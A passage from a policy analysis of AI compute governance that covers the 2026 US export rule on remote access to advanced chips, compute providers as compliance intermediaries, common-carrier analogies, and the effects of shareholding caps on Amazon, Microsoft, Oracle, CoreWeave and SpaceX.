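Microsoft chose whom to stop serving, but the US government now makes some of these choices for data centres outside the United States, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, wants to prevent companies from renting abroad the advanced chips that they are barred from buying (BIS 2026). The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

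A data centre needs a licence if its chips give such companies more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is roughly 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750. That many H100s would provide less than 0.1% of the capacity planned for OpenAI's Abilene campus. A customer with 750 H100s would need over three years for a training run that 10,000 could finish in 90 days.

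The rule counts capacity across linked data centres that share work as one system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up what it supplies to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would need a licence only if their totals must be combined.

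The rule is hard to avoid by setting up a subsidiary because it depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is. A company in Singapore with local directors and staff is still a restricted customer if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai, however many of its directors are independent. BIS already applied the same test to buyers of advanced chips from November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The test may still miss a company in which three unrelated Chinese shareholders each own 30%, since it might have no parent. A separate BIS rule of September 2025 would add such stakes together, but only for blacklisted owners, and only if their combined share is at least 50%. BIS (2025) suspended that rule until 9 November 2026.

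Under the November rule, a data centre operator may also need a licence because of whom its customer serves. For example, a Malaysian operator may need one if it rents chips to a Japanese lab that trains a model for a Chinese company. The same applies if the lab only provides the Chinese company with a finished model, so the chip rule can also affect model hosts.

Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to include in their contracts the rights to audit, suspend and terminate customers. Operators will probably use those rights cautiously at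 first, and some may refuse any customer with a complicated Chinese connection because checking the connection costs more than the business is worth.

A data centre that starts serving a restricted company at this scale needs a licence, even if it bought the chips lawfully years ago, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and computing that only recommends products or content is exempt.

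Ownership can also work in a company's favour. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but a recipient with an American ultimate parent is exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian provider may therefore have to wait for a licence that a nearby American-owned competitor does not need.

BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Anyone challenging the restrictions in court could cite both facts. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to exported chips, which it clearly has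 some power to do.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Governments already use banks to detect money laundering, and several researchers have proposed a similar role for compute providers. Heim and colleagues describe four parts of this role: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against violators. The main argument is that thousands of companies can develop AI and can move their staff and code across borders, but large-scale training needs many chips in a few buildings. The owners of those buildings already keep billing records that show how much each customer used.

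In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. A presidential order of January 2021 had already told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check foreign customers' identities, but its aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would require these checks by American providers and their foreign resellers. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department is not known to have adopted the rule, which Ramzanali's bill would order it to complete.

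The 2024 proposal relied mainly on identification and reports, so customers could have kept working while officials considered a case. The November 2026 rule requires a licence, so work must stop until officials decide. This gives more protection against dangerous customers but also delays harmless ones.

Customers can weaken either system by dividing their work among providers. A Chinese company might rent 600 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at all of them, though an older control could apply if it was the main user of one. Slow connections between sites would make it difficult to train one large model this way, but the company could run finished models on all five.

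A more serious objection is that the job gives providers information they could misuse. Suppose a lab rents chips in Singapore from a cloud company that sells competing models. To comply with the November rule, the cloud company may have to ask who buys the lab's models and who owns those buyers, which would be valuable information for its own sales staff. An information barrier like the one FERC's Order 889 imposed on electricity companies would let compliance staff ask these questions without sharing the answers with sales staff. Sending ownership data directly to the government or an independent checking service would be safer still, but someone would have to pay for it.

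### Common carriage on the telephone network

Telephone companies have the oldest general duty to serve among the industries compared here. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an American common carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request". Its charges and practices must be just and reasonable, and it may not discriminate unjustly between customers. A customer can complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or sue for damages. A carrier generally needs the FCC's permission to end a service to a community.

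A telephone company carries calls without judging their content. Federal wiretap law prohibits carriers from listening at random, except to check service quality. This made a broad duty to serve easier to accept, because nobody expected the company to prevent every fraud planned on its lines.

Equal terms were not enough when an infrastructure company competed with its customers. AT&T owned most local networks and also sold long-distance calls, and its rival MCI could not reach customers without AT&T's local lines. After years of disputes over connections, a settlement between the government and AT&T separated the local companies from the long-distance business in 1984. The new local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equally good access.

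A business does not become a common carrier just because many people need it. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that the Communications Act does not let the FCC treat broadband internet providers as common carriers. Without a new statute, a court would be even less likely to impose common carrier duties on compute providers and model hosts, because compute providers negotiate individual contracts and model hosts reserve the right to choose their customers.

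### Where AI providers differ

The entries below describe the general position in the United States, but use European grid rules where those are clearer. The last column gives the main reason for the difference from AI.

| | Electricity grid | Clearing house | Telephone company | AI provider | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Yes, within capacity | Yes, for firms that meet the criteria | Yes, on reasonable request | None in general | Law |
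| Published criteria | Tariff | Membership rules | Published terms | Terms of service, but few rules for allocating chips or vetted access | Law |
| Grounds for refusal | Mainly lack of capacity or danger to the network | Mainly financial or operational risk | Mainly non-payment or unlawful use | Almost any lawful reason | Mostly law |
| Notice | Reasons for refusal in the EU; emergency cuts can be immediate | Notice of refusal; can suspend a failing member at once | Regulator's approval before ending a service to a community | Whatever the contract provides | Law |
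| Appeal | Energy regulator | Financial regulator | FCC or a court | The provider itself, or a contract claim | Law |
| Ability to inspect use | Measures power, not its purpose | Sees each trade it clears | May not normally listen to calls | Compute provider sees quantities; model host sees requests | Technology |
| Operator competes for the same capacity | At integrated utilities | Sometimes, through affiliated members | Formerly, in long-distance calls | Often | Both |

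Most of these differences come from law, which Congress could change without any new technology. For example, it could require compute providers to publish how they allocate scarce chips, as clearing houses publish their membership criteria. But the difference in how well providers can inspect use comes from the technology itself. A model host can assess each request because the model has to process it, while a grid operator can't tell from a factory's electricity use whether it is making medicine or explosives.

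The situation in the last row arises because the same chips can serve the provider's own lab or a customer's, and because the law lets one company own both a compute business and a lab.

### Whether a duty to serve would conflict with safety

A lab might object that if it had to serve everyone who meets published conditions, it could not cut off a suspected attacker before the suspicion was confirmed. Criminals would read the conditions and arrange to meet them. A dangerous user could stay connected for weeks during an appeal. The lab also knows more about its model than a judge does, and an attack it failed to stop might do far more harm than wrongly refusing a customer.

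Under telephone law, a carrier can have a duty to serve and still refuse dangerous or unlawful use. Since 1961, American carriers have had to cut off a line when police notify them in writing that it is being used for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court to restore the line. The FCC also lets carriers block calls that are probably illegal. A legitimate caller blocked by mistake can complain free of charge and must get an update within 24 hours. In both cases, the customer has recourse outside the company that made the decision.

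In urgent cases, an AI host could reverse the order by cutting off access first and having the decision reviewed soon afterwards. The host would give the customer a short reason and give a reviewer the full evidence in private. If the reviewer found no danger within, say, five working days, the host would have to restore access. This would keep a real attacker disconnected during the review and limit the interruption for a wrongly suspected start-up to about a week, so that the mistake would not put it out of business.

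Providers can publish access criteria without revealing their detection methods. Daybreak applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, but the requirements don't include the patterns that set off OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could add a deadline for decisions and written reasons for refusals without helping attackers much.

After the Fable suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring the danger of each method of bypassing safeguards on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work. The government might have scored it differently, and no outsider could check. Still, a dispute over one of four published scores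 would have been easier to resolve than a dispute over an order with no technical explanation.

Appeals cannot work for single requests because there would be too many of them. A host that handles 500 million requests a day and blocks one in a thousand would face up to 500,000 appeals daily. An auditor could instead take a random sample of 2,000 blocked requests and estimate the share that were harmless to within about two percentage points. The regulator could then compare that share for the host's competitors with the share for everyone else. If the share were three times as high for a coding tool that competes with the host, the host would have to explain why.

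A duty to serve is easier to justify for compute than for models. A reviewer can check identity, ownership, payment and the number of chips, and the export rule already requires providers to know most of these. For hosted models, a narrower non-discrimination rule with an exception for danger seems more workable, since the host has to judge what people do with the model. In a shortage, a duty to serve would still need a rule for dividing the chips.

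### What a cap or an independent board could have changed

An ownership cap at Microsoft would not have affected the Israeli case, because no shareholder controls the company. Most of its directors are already independent of management, and neither Microsoft's accounts nor its board could show what was in the customer's files. Independent directors could have ordered a review before a newspaper report prompted one, but only if someone had told them to look into the case.

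The government issued the Fable order, and Anthropic would have had to obey it regardless of who owned the company or sat on its board. A cap on Amazon's stake would not have stopped Amazon's researchers from testing the model or talking to officials. An independent board might have asked Anthropic to prepare a way to verify users' nationality. Anthropic could then have blocked the foreigners the order named and kept the model available to many Americans, instead of shutting it off for everyone.

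An independent board could have made more difference to Astra. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release or require restrictions. Directors without ties to the security industry could check whether the company had chosen its testers for their skill or their business. But a safety committee exists to prevent harm, so it is more likely to narrow access than to help a firm OpenAI has left out.

An ownership cap could have prevented the Cursor dispute only if Congress had limited who may own Cursor, OpenAI's customer. If AI labs could own no more than 20% of a coding tool that resells their competitors' models, SpaceX could not have bought Cursor, and OpenAI could not have cancelled over a change of control. A cap on ownership of OpenAI itself would not have helped Cursor, and a board acting in OpenAI's interest could well have approved the cutoff.

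## What a shareholding cap would change at today's providers

A shareholding cap would barely change Amazon or Microsoft, but at each of Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, one person has more than a third of the votes, and a cap could end that. The outcome depends on the cap's percentage, whether it counts shares or votes, and whether it applies to the listed company or to its cloud business.

### The largest holders

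The table uses three caps that have precedents. FERC let electricity companies hold 5% of a grid operator's votes without individual review, Australia set a limit of 15% for ASX, and Ramzanali's sample bill treats 25% as control. The excess is the largest holder's stake minus the cap, in percentage points, or zero if the stake is smaller. The excesses and all other calculated figures are this reference's own, based on company filings and market data.

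| Company and measure | Largest holder | Stake | Excess over 5% | Over 15% | Over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shares and votes | Jeff Bezos | 8.8% | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft, shares and votes | BlackRock | 8.2% | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabet, shares that carry votes | Larry Page | 5.8% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabet, votes | Larry Page | 27.4% | 22.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Oracle, shares and votes | Larry Ellison | 40.2% | 35.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
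| CoreWeave, shares | Magnetar | 14.0% | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoreWeave, votes | Michael Intrator | 38.7% | 33.7 | 23.7 | 13.7 |
| SpaceX, shares | Elon Musk | about 50% | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| SpaceX, votes | Elon Musk | 85.1% | 80.1 | 70.1 | 60.1 |

Amazon (2026), Alphabet (2026) and CoreWeave (*Proxy Statement*, 2026) list their main shareholders in the proxy statements for their 2026 annual meetings. Alphabet's figure for the asset manager BlackRock dates from 2023, so BlackRock may now hold more shares than Page. The figure for the Microsoft stake comes from the market data site Simply Wall St.

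Ellison, Oracle's founder, has 1.158 billion shares according to CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation*, or about 40.2% of the 2.88 billion total in Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). Simply Wall St puts his stake at 37.2%, apparently because it uses a larger total. On that figure, the amount by which he exceeds each cap would be three percentage points lower.

Musk's 85.1% of the votes comes from SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, issued before it listed. investingLive (2026) reports that he had 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. If SpaceX had no other stock, these figures imply he owned about half the company. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave lower figures in April, 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. Since the prospectus, SpaceX has issued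 shares to new investors and to Cursor's owners. If it raised the full $75 billion it was seeking, at its target valuation of $1.75 trillion, Musk would still have about 84% of the votes.

### Companies without a controlling shareholder

Nobody controls Amazon or Microsoft through shares. A cap of 15 or 25% would not force any shareholder in either company to sell, and would only prevent a customer, competitor or foreign state from building a large stake later. The price already makes that difficult. At Amazon's May 2026 market value of $2.9 trillion, a 15% stake would cost about $435 billion.

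A 5% cap on shareholdings in Amazon would force large sales without removing anyone from control. Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026) lists three holders above that level: Bezos with 8.8%, BlackRock with 6.8% and a unit of the asset manager Vanguard with 5.9%. Together they would have to sell about 704 million shares, worth $189 billion at the mid-May price. The proceeds would go to the three sellers, so the sales would not fund Amazon's data centres.

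### Founders with special shares

Alphabet, CoreWeave and SpaceX all have ten-vote shares. If a founder owns all of a company's ten-vote shares, and those shares make up a fraction *s* of its stock, the founder has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. One eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1%, is enough for half the votes. At CoreWeave, the three founders' ten-vote shares make up 18.4% of the stock and carry 69.3% of the votes.

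A 15% cap that applied to shares but not votes would leave these founders in control. CoreWeave's largest shareholder, the investment firm Magnetar, has 14.0% of the stock, counting its rights to buy new shares, but only 5.3% of the votes. Intrator, the chief executive, has 11.3% of the stock and 38.7% of the votes.

At Alphabet, the founders could comply with a cap on votes without selling any shares. Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of the votes. Brin also has about 360 million non-voting Class C shares, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), and his total holding is about 5.9% of Alphabet's stock. A Class B share loses nine of its ten votes when its owner converts it into a Class A share. To get down to 15% of the votes each, or 30% together, Page would have to convert about 273 million of his 389 million Class B shares and Brin about 239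 million of his 359 million.

Other shareholders cannot force this change. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal to give each share one vote, phased in over seven years or another justified period. Page and Brin have enough votes to defeat such a proposal on their own.

A 25% cap would force Musk to sell about half his SpaceX shares, worth some $440 billion at the company's target valuation, because giving up his extra votes would still leave him with too much of the stock. Ellison has no shares with extra votes and would have to sell about 438 million Oracle shares. Oracle could instead dilute his stake to 25% by issuing 1.75 billion new shares to other investors, but that would increase its share count by 61%.

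A vote cap at any of the three levels would also end SpaceX's exemption from Nasdaq's general requirement that a majority of a listed company's directors be independent. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. Other protections for insiders could remain. Wang, writing for Reuters, reports that the filing also includes provisions that could limit shareholders' influence on board elections and send certain legal claims to arbitration.

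### Cloud businesses with a single owner

Amazon owns all of AWS, so a cap on AWS itself would give very different results. Amazon's stake would exceed a 5% cap by 95 percentage points, a 15% cap by 85 and a 25% cap by 75. The same figures apply to Microsoft's, Google's and Oracle's cloud businesses. CoreWeave is the exception among the six providers, because renting out computing capacity is the listed company's main business.

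A 15% cap applied to AWS itself would make Amazon give up 85% of the business. If AWS is worth 60% of Amazon, roughly its share of operating income in the year to March 2025, that stake would be worth about $1.5 trillion. No buyer could pay that much, so Amazon would probably distribute the shares to its own shareholders. Jeff Bezos, who chairs Amazon's board, would then receive about 7.5% of AWS directly, while Amazon kept 15%. If the rule counted the two stakes together, the total of 22.5% would exceed the cap.

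Such a cap would come close to structural separation, but Amazon could remain the largest shareholder in AWS and keep an influence that Ramzanali's bill would not allow.

### Adding up several holders

If three AI labs each own 14% of a compute provider, each complies with a 15% single-holder cap. Together they have 42% of the votes, which is a majority whenever shareholders cast fewer than 84% of all votes. A cap on customers' combined shareholding would apply to them without proof that they had coordinated. A 40% cap would require the labs to sell two percentage points in total, and a 15% cap would require them to sell 27. The rule would need to specify who sells, for example each lab in proportion to its stake.

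Nvidia, the trading firm Jane Street and Magnetar are both customers of CoreWeave and investors in it. Excluding rights to buy more shares, they together own 26% of its stock but have only about 10% of the votes. A 15% aggregate cap would affect them if it counted shares but not if it counted votes. Nvidia paid CoreWeave $326.3 million for cloud services in 2025. Jane Street paid $100 million that year and $220.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. A Magnetar fund put down a deposit of about $230 million to reserve capacity for companies it invests in.

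Before CoreWeave listed in March 2025, Magnetar, Nvidia, entities affiliated with the asset manager Fidelity, and the founders had a written agreement on how to vote in board elections. A regulator could easily have combined their stakes under a rule on shareholders acting together. The agreement ended with the listing, and an aggregate cap is more useful against investors who no longer need a written agreement to coordinate their votes.

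### Index funds

BlackRock and Vanguard own large stakes in most big American companies because many of their funds track a stock index. These funds buy Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet according to their size, whatever the manager thinks of them. Without an exemption, a 5% cap would force the funds to hold less than the index requires.

The size of Vanguard's stake depends on whether a regulator combines the holdings of its units, which have reported separately since Vanguard reorganised in January 2026. Two of those units are among Amazon's ten largest holders, with 5.9% and 1.2%. Only the first exceeds a 5% cap on its own, by 0.9 points, but together they exceed it by about two points. At Microsoft, Investing.com's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* treats Vanguard as one holder with 9.7%, which would make it a larger shareholder than BlackRock.

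A cap on votes would miss nearly all of Vanguard's stake in Amazon if it counted only the voting power the manager reports. In its last report as a single group, Vanguard had 771 million Amazon shares but voting power over only 12 million of them, or 0.1% of the company. Its funds presumably had the other votes.

American bank regulators already make exceptions for asset managers that promise to stay passive. They generally presume that an investor with 10% of a listed bank's votes may control it. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation signed agreements with Vanguard in December 2024 and with BlackRock shortly afterwards. These let the two managers exceed 10% at banks the agency supervises without the usual advance notice, as long as they do not seek board seats or try to influence a bank's management or policies.

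FERC has given both managers similar permissions for electricity companies. Each manager's funds may together hold up to 20% of a utility's votes, with no single fund above 10%, provided that the manager does not try to control the utility. Both agencies may have changed their terms since. An exemption with limits like FERC's would let BlackRock and Vanguard keep their present stakes in Amazon even under a general cap of 5%.

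Passive investors still vote, and large asset managers talk to the companies they invest in. In February 2025, SEC staff advised that an investor may no longer count as passive for reporting purposes if it makes its support for directors conditional on a change of policy. That gives regulators a workable test for open pressure, but a manager's preferences can influence a board without an explicit threat.

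The same managers also own shares in all three hyperscalers, and their funds may gain little if one cloud company wins customers from another by cutting prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that air fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had the same large investors. Other economists have disputed their method, and the result may not apply to cloud computing. Exempting managers only because they are passive would not address this concern, because a manager can own shares in competing companies without contacting any of them.

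### Ways around a cap

An investor can influence a provider through debt. In 2023, Magnetar and the investment firm Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to a CoreWeave subsidiary. Substantially all of the subsidiary's assets and all of its shares secure the loan, so after a default the lenders could take over the business without buying any stock. Chip makers also back loans. The Information's *Coreweave* lists a report that AMD would back a $300 million loan to the data-centre developer Crusoe, following Nvidia's approach.

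Debt can also turn into shares. In 2021, Magnetar bought $50 million of convertible notes, which converted three years later into 24.5 million CoreWeave shares, about 4.5% of today's stock. A cap that counted only existing shares would not have covered the notes until they converted.

Magnetar's warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price, have a similar effect. Magnetar has 65.5 million Class A shares, or 14.8% of that class, and would be within a 15% cap on each class of stock. Its warrants cover another 12.1 million shares, and counting them would raise its stake to 17.1%. It could buy 7.8 million of those shares at $0.0005 each, or less than $4,000 in total, although they were worth about $850 million at the price Jane Street paid in April 2026. Company filings already count shares that an investor can obtain within 60 days, and a cap should do the same.

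An investor can have board rights without a large stake. Until November 2025, Magnetar could nominate a CoreWeave director if it had no representative on the board and kept at least 4.98 million shares, or about 0.9% of CoreWeave's current stock. CoreWeave has also hired two former Magnetar executives to work on financing, including one who had been on its board. The hires may only bring expertise, but a limit on votes would not affect any influence they give Magnetar.

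Suppliers and customers may be able to influence a provider without owning shares in it. CoreWeave gets all its AI chips from Nvidia and attributes this to its contracts with customers. Nvidia has 3.3% of CoreWeave's votes, which is below all three caps, but it would have the same power over CoreWeave's chip supply if it owned no shares.

SpaceX depends heavily on a single customer. Its contract to supply Anthropic with compute is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, or 80% of the $18.67 billion SpaceX earned from all its businesses in 2025. Musk controls the votes, but Anthropic can bargain hard over price and delivery. Oracle also relies on its customers for finance. It told investors that for most of its recent large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance for the chips or buy and supply the chips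 themselves.

Counting warrants and convertible debt toward the cap would close the simplest loopholes. Loans and supply contracts need a broader test of control, like the one in the EU's proposed cloud rules. Ordinary loans and long contracts help pay for new buildings, so a regulator should look for particular terms, such as a lender's right to choose directors or a customer's right to keep competitors out.

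### The effect on investment

The main objection to a cap is that data centres need enormous amounts of money, and some investors will provide it only in return for a large stake. A cap also removes the chance that a buyer will pay extra for control. If investors pay less for the shares as a result, the company has to issue more of them to raise the same amount.

Amazon and Microsoft are good evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because they have the two largest shares of the cloud market and neither has a shareholder with 10%. Investors have also bought new securities from Alphabet without gaining control. In June 2026 Alphabet sold two series of depositary shares for $8.375 billion each (Alphabet (2026)), while its founders kept more than half the votes. Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity, and within days it had raised $30 billion through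 bonds and convertible preferred shares.

However, these companies were already large and profitable. Bezos owned more than 40% of Amazon when it listed in 1997, so a 25% cap then would have forced him to sell shares while the company was small and its prospects uncertain. The record of widely held companies provides little evidence of how new ones find their first investors.

At CoreWeave, the effect of a cap would depend on its level and on whether it counted shares or votes. In the first four months of 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of the company's shares and Jane Street bought about $1 billion. A 5% cap on shares would have blocked at least $2.1 billion of this investment. Nvidia already owned about 4.8% of the company and could have bought only about $75 million more before reaching the limit. A 15% cap on shares or a 5% cap on votes would have allowed both purchases in full.

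Caps also set a minimum number of owners. A company needs at least 20 shareholders under a 5% cap, seven under a 15% cap and four under a 25% cap. The joint venture that owns OpenAI's Abilene campus has three partners, so it could not have met any of these limits if a cap had covered data-centre owners. Sommers made a similar point about new clearing houses in 2010. Exempting providers below a certain computing capacity, then giving them several years to comply once they exceed it, would solve most of this problem.

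Forced sales could still compete with a company's own fundraising. To meet a 25% cap, Ellison would have to sell about $44 billion of Oracle stock at the price implied by Simply Wall St's figures, almost as much as Oracle planned to raise. Investors who bought his shares would have less money for Oracle's new ones. He has also pledged 346 million shares, about 12% of the company, as security for personal loans (Oracle, 2025), so a quick sale at a low price could cause trouble with his lenders. A five-year deadline like FERC's would reduce that risk.

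The objection is strongest against a 5% cap on shares, which would block useful investment in CoreWeave and force some shareholders to sell Amazon stock even though nobody controls the company. A cap of 15% or 25% on votes would do far less damage, particularly where founders can comply by converting their special shares.

### Managers without a large owner

Small shareholders have little reason to supervise managers, a weakness of dispersed ownership that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in 1932. An investor with 0.01% of Amazon owns stock worth about $290 million. If the investor spends $1 million investigating a problem and the result makes Amazon $5 billion more valuable, its shares rise by only $500,000. A founder with 9% would gain $450 million from the same investigation, so a cap can remove the shareholder with the best reason to challenge managers.

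Amazon's board made a related argument in 2026 when it opposed a proposal for an independent chair, telling shareholders that Bezos's large stake aligned his interests with those of other long-term investors. It also pointed to its fully independent committees and its lead independent director, Jamie Gorelick, who helps approve agendas and chairs meetings when Bezos is absent. These arrangements can help if managers hide a problem or pay themselves too much. They do less for customers who want fair access to chips, because the directors act on Amazon's behalf.

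Shareholders may not get to vote on such questions either. Amazon left seven shareholder proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one requesting a report on customer due diligence for certain products and services. Amazon said that proposal did not qualify under SEC rules because earlier versions had received too little support.

A cap could nevertheless make independent directors more accountable to other shareholders. Under Oracle's policy, a director in an uncontested election must offer to resign if at least as many votes are withheld as cast in favour. If all shares voted and Ellison supported the director, other shareholders would have to withhold about 84% of their votes to trigger that offer. If a cap reduced Ellison's stake to 15%, the figure would fall to 59%.

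Even then, the rest of Oracle's board could refuse the resignation and keep the director until the next annual meeting. Shareholders who want someone else can nominate their own candidates at the meeting. But Oracle includes these candidates in its own proxy materials only if the nominating shareholder, or a group of up to 20, has held at least 3% of the company for three years. At roughly $101 a share, that stake would cost almost $9 billion.
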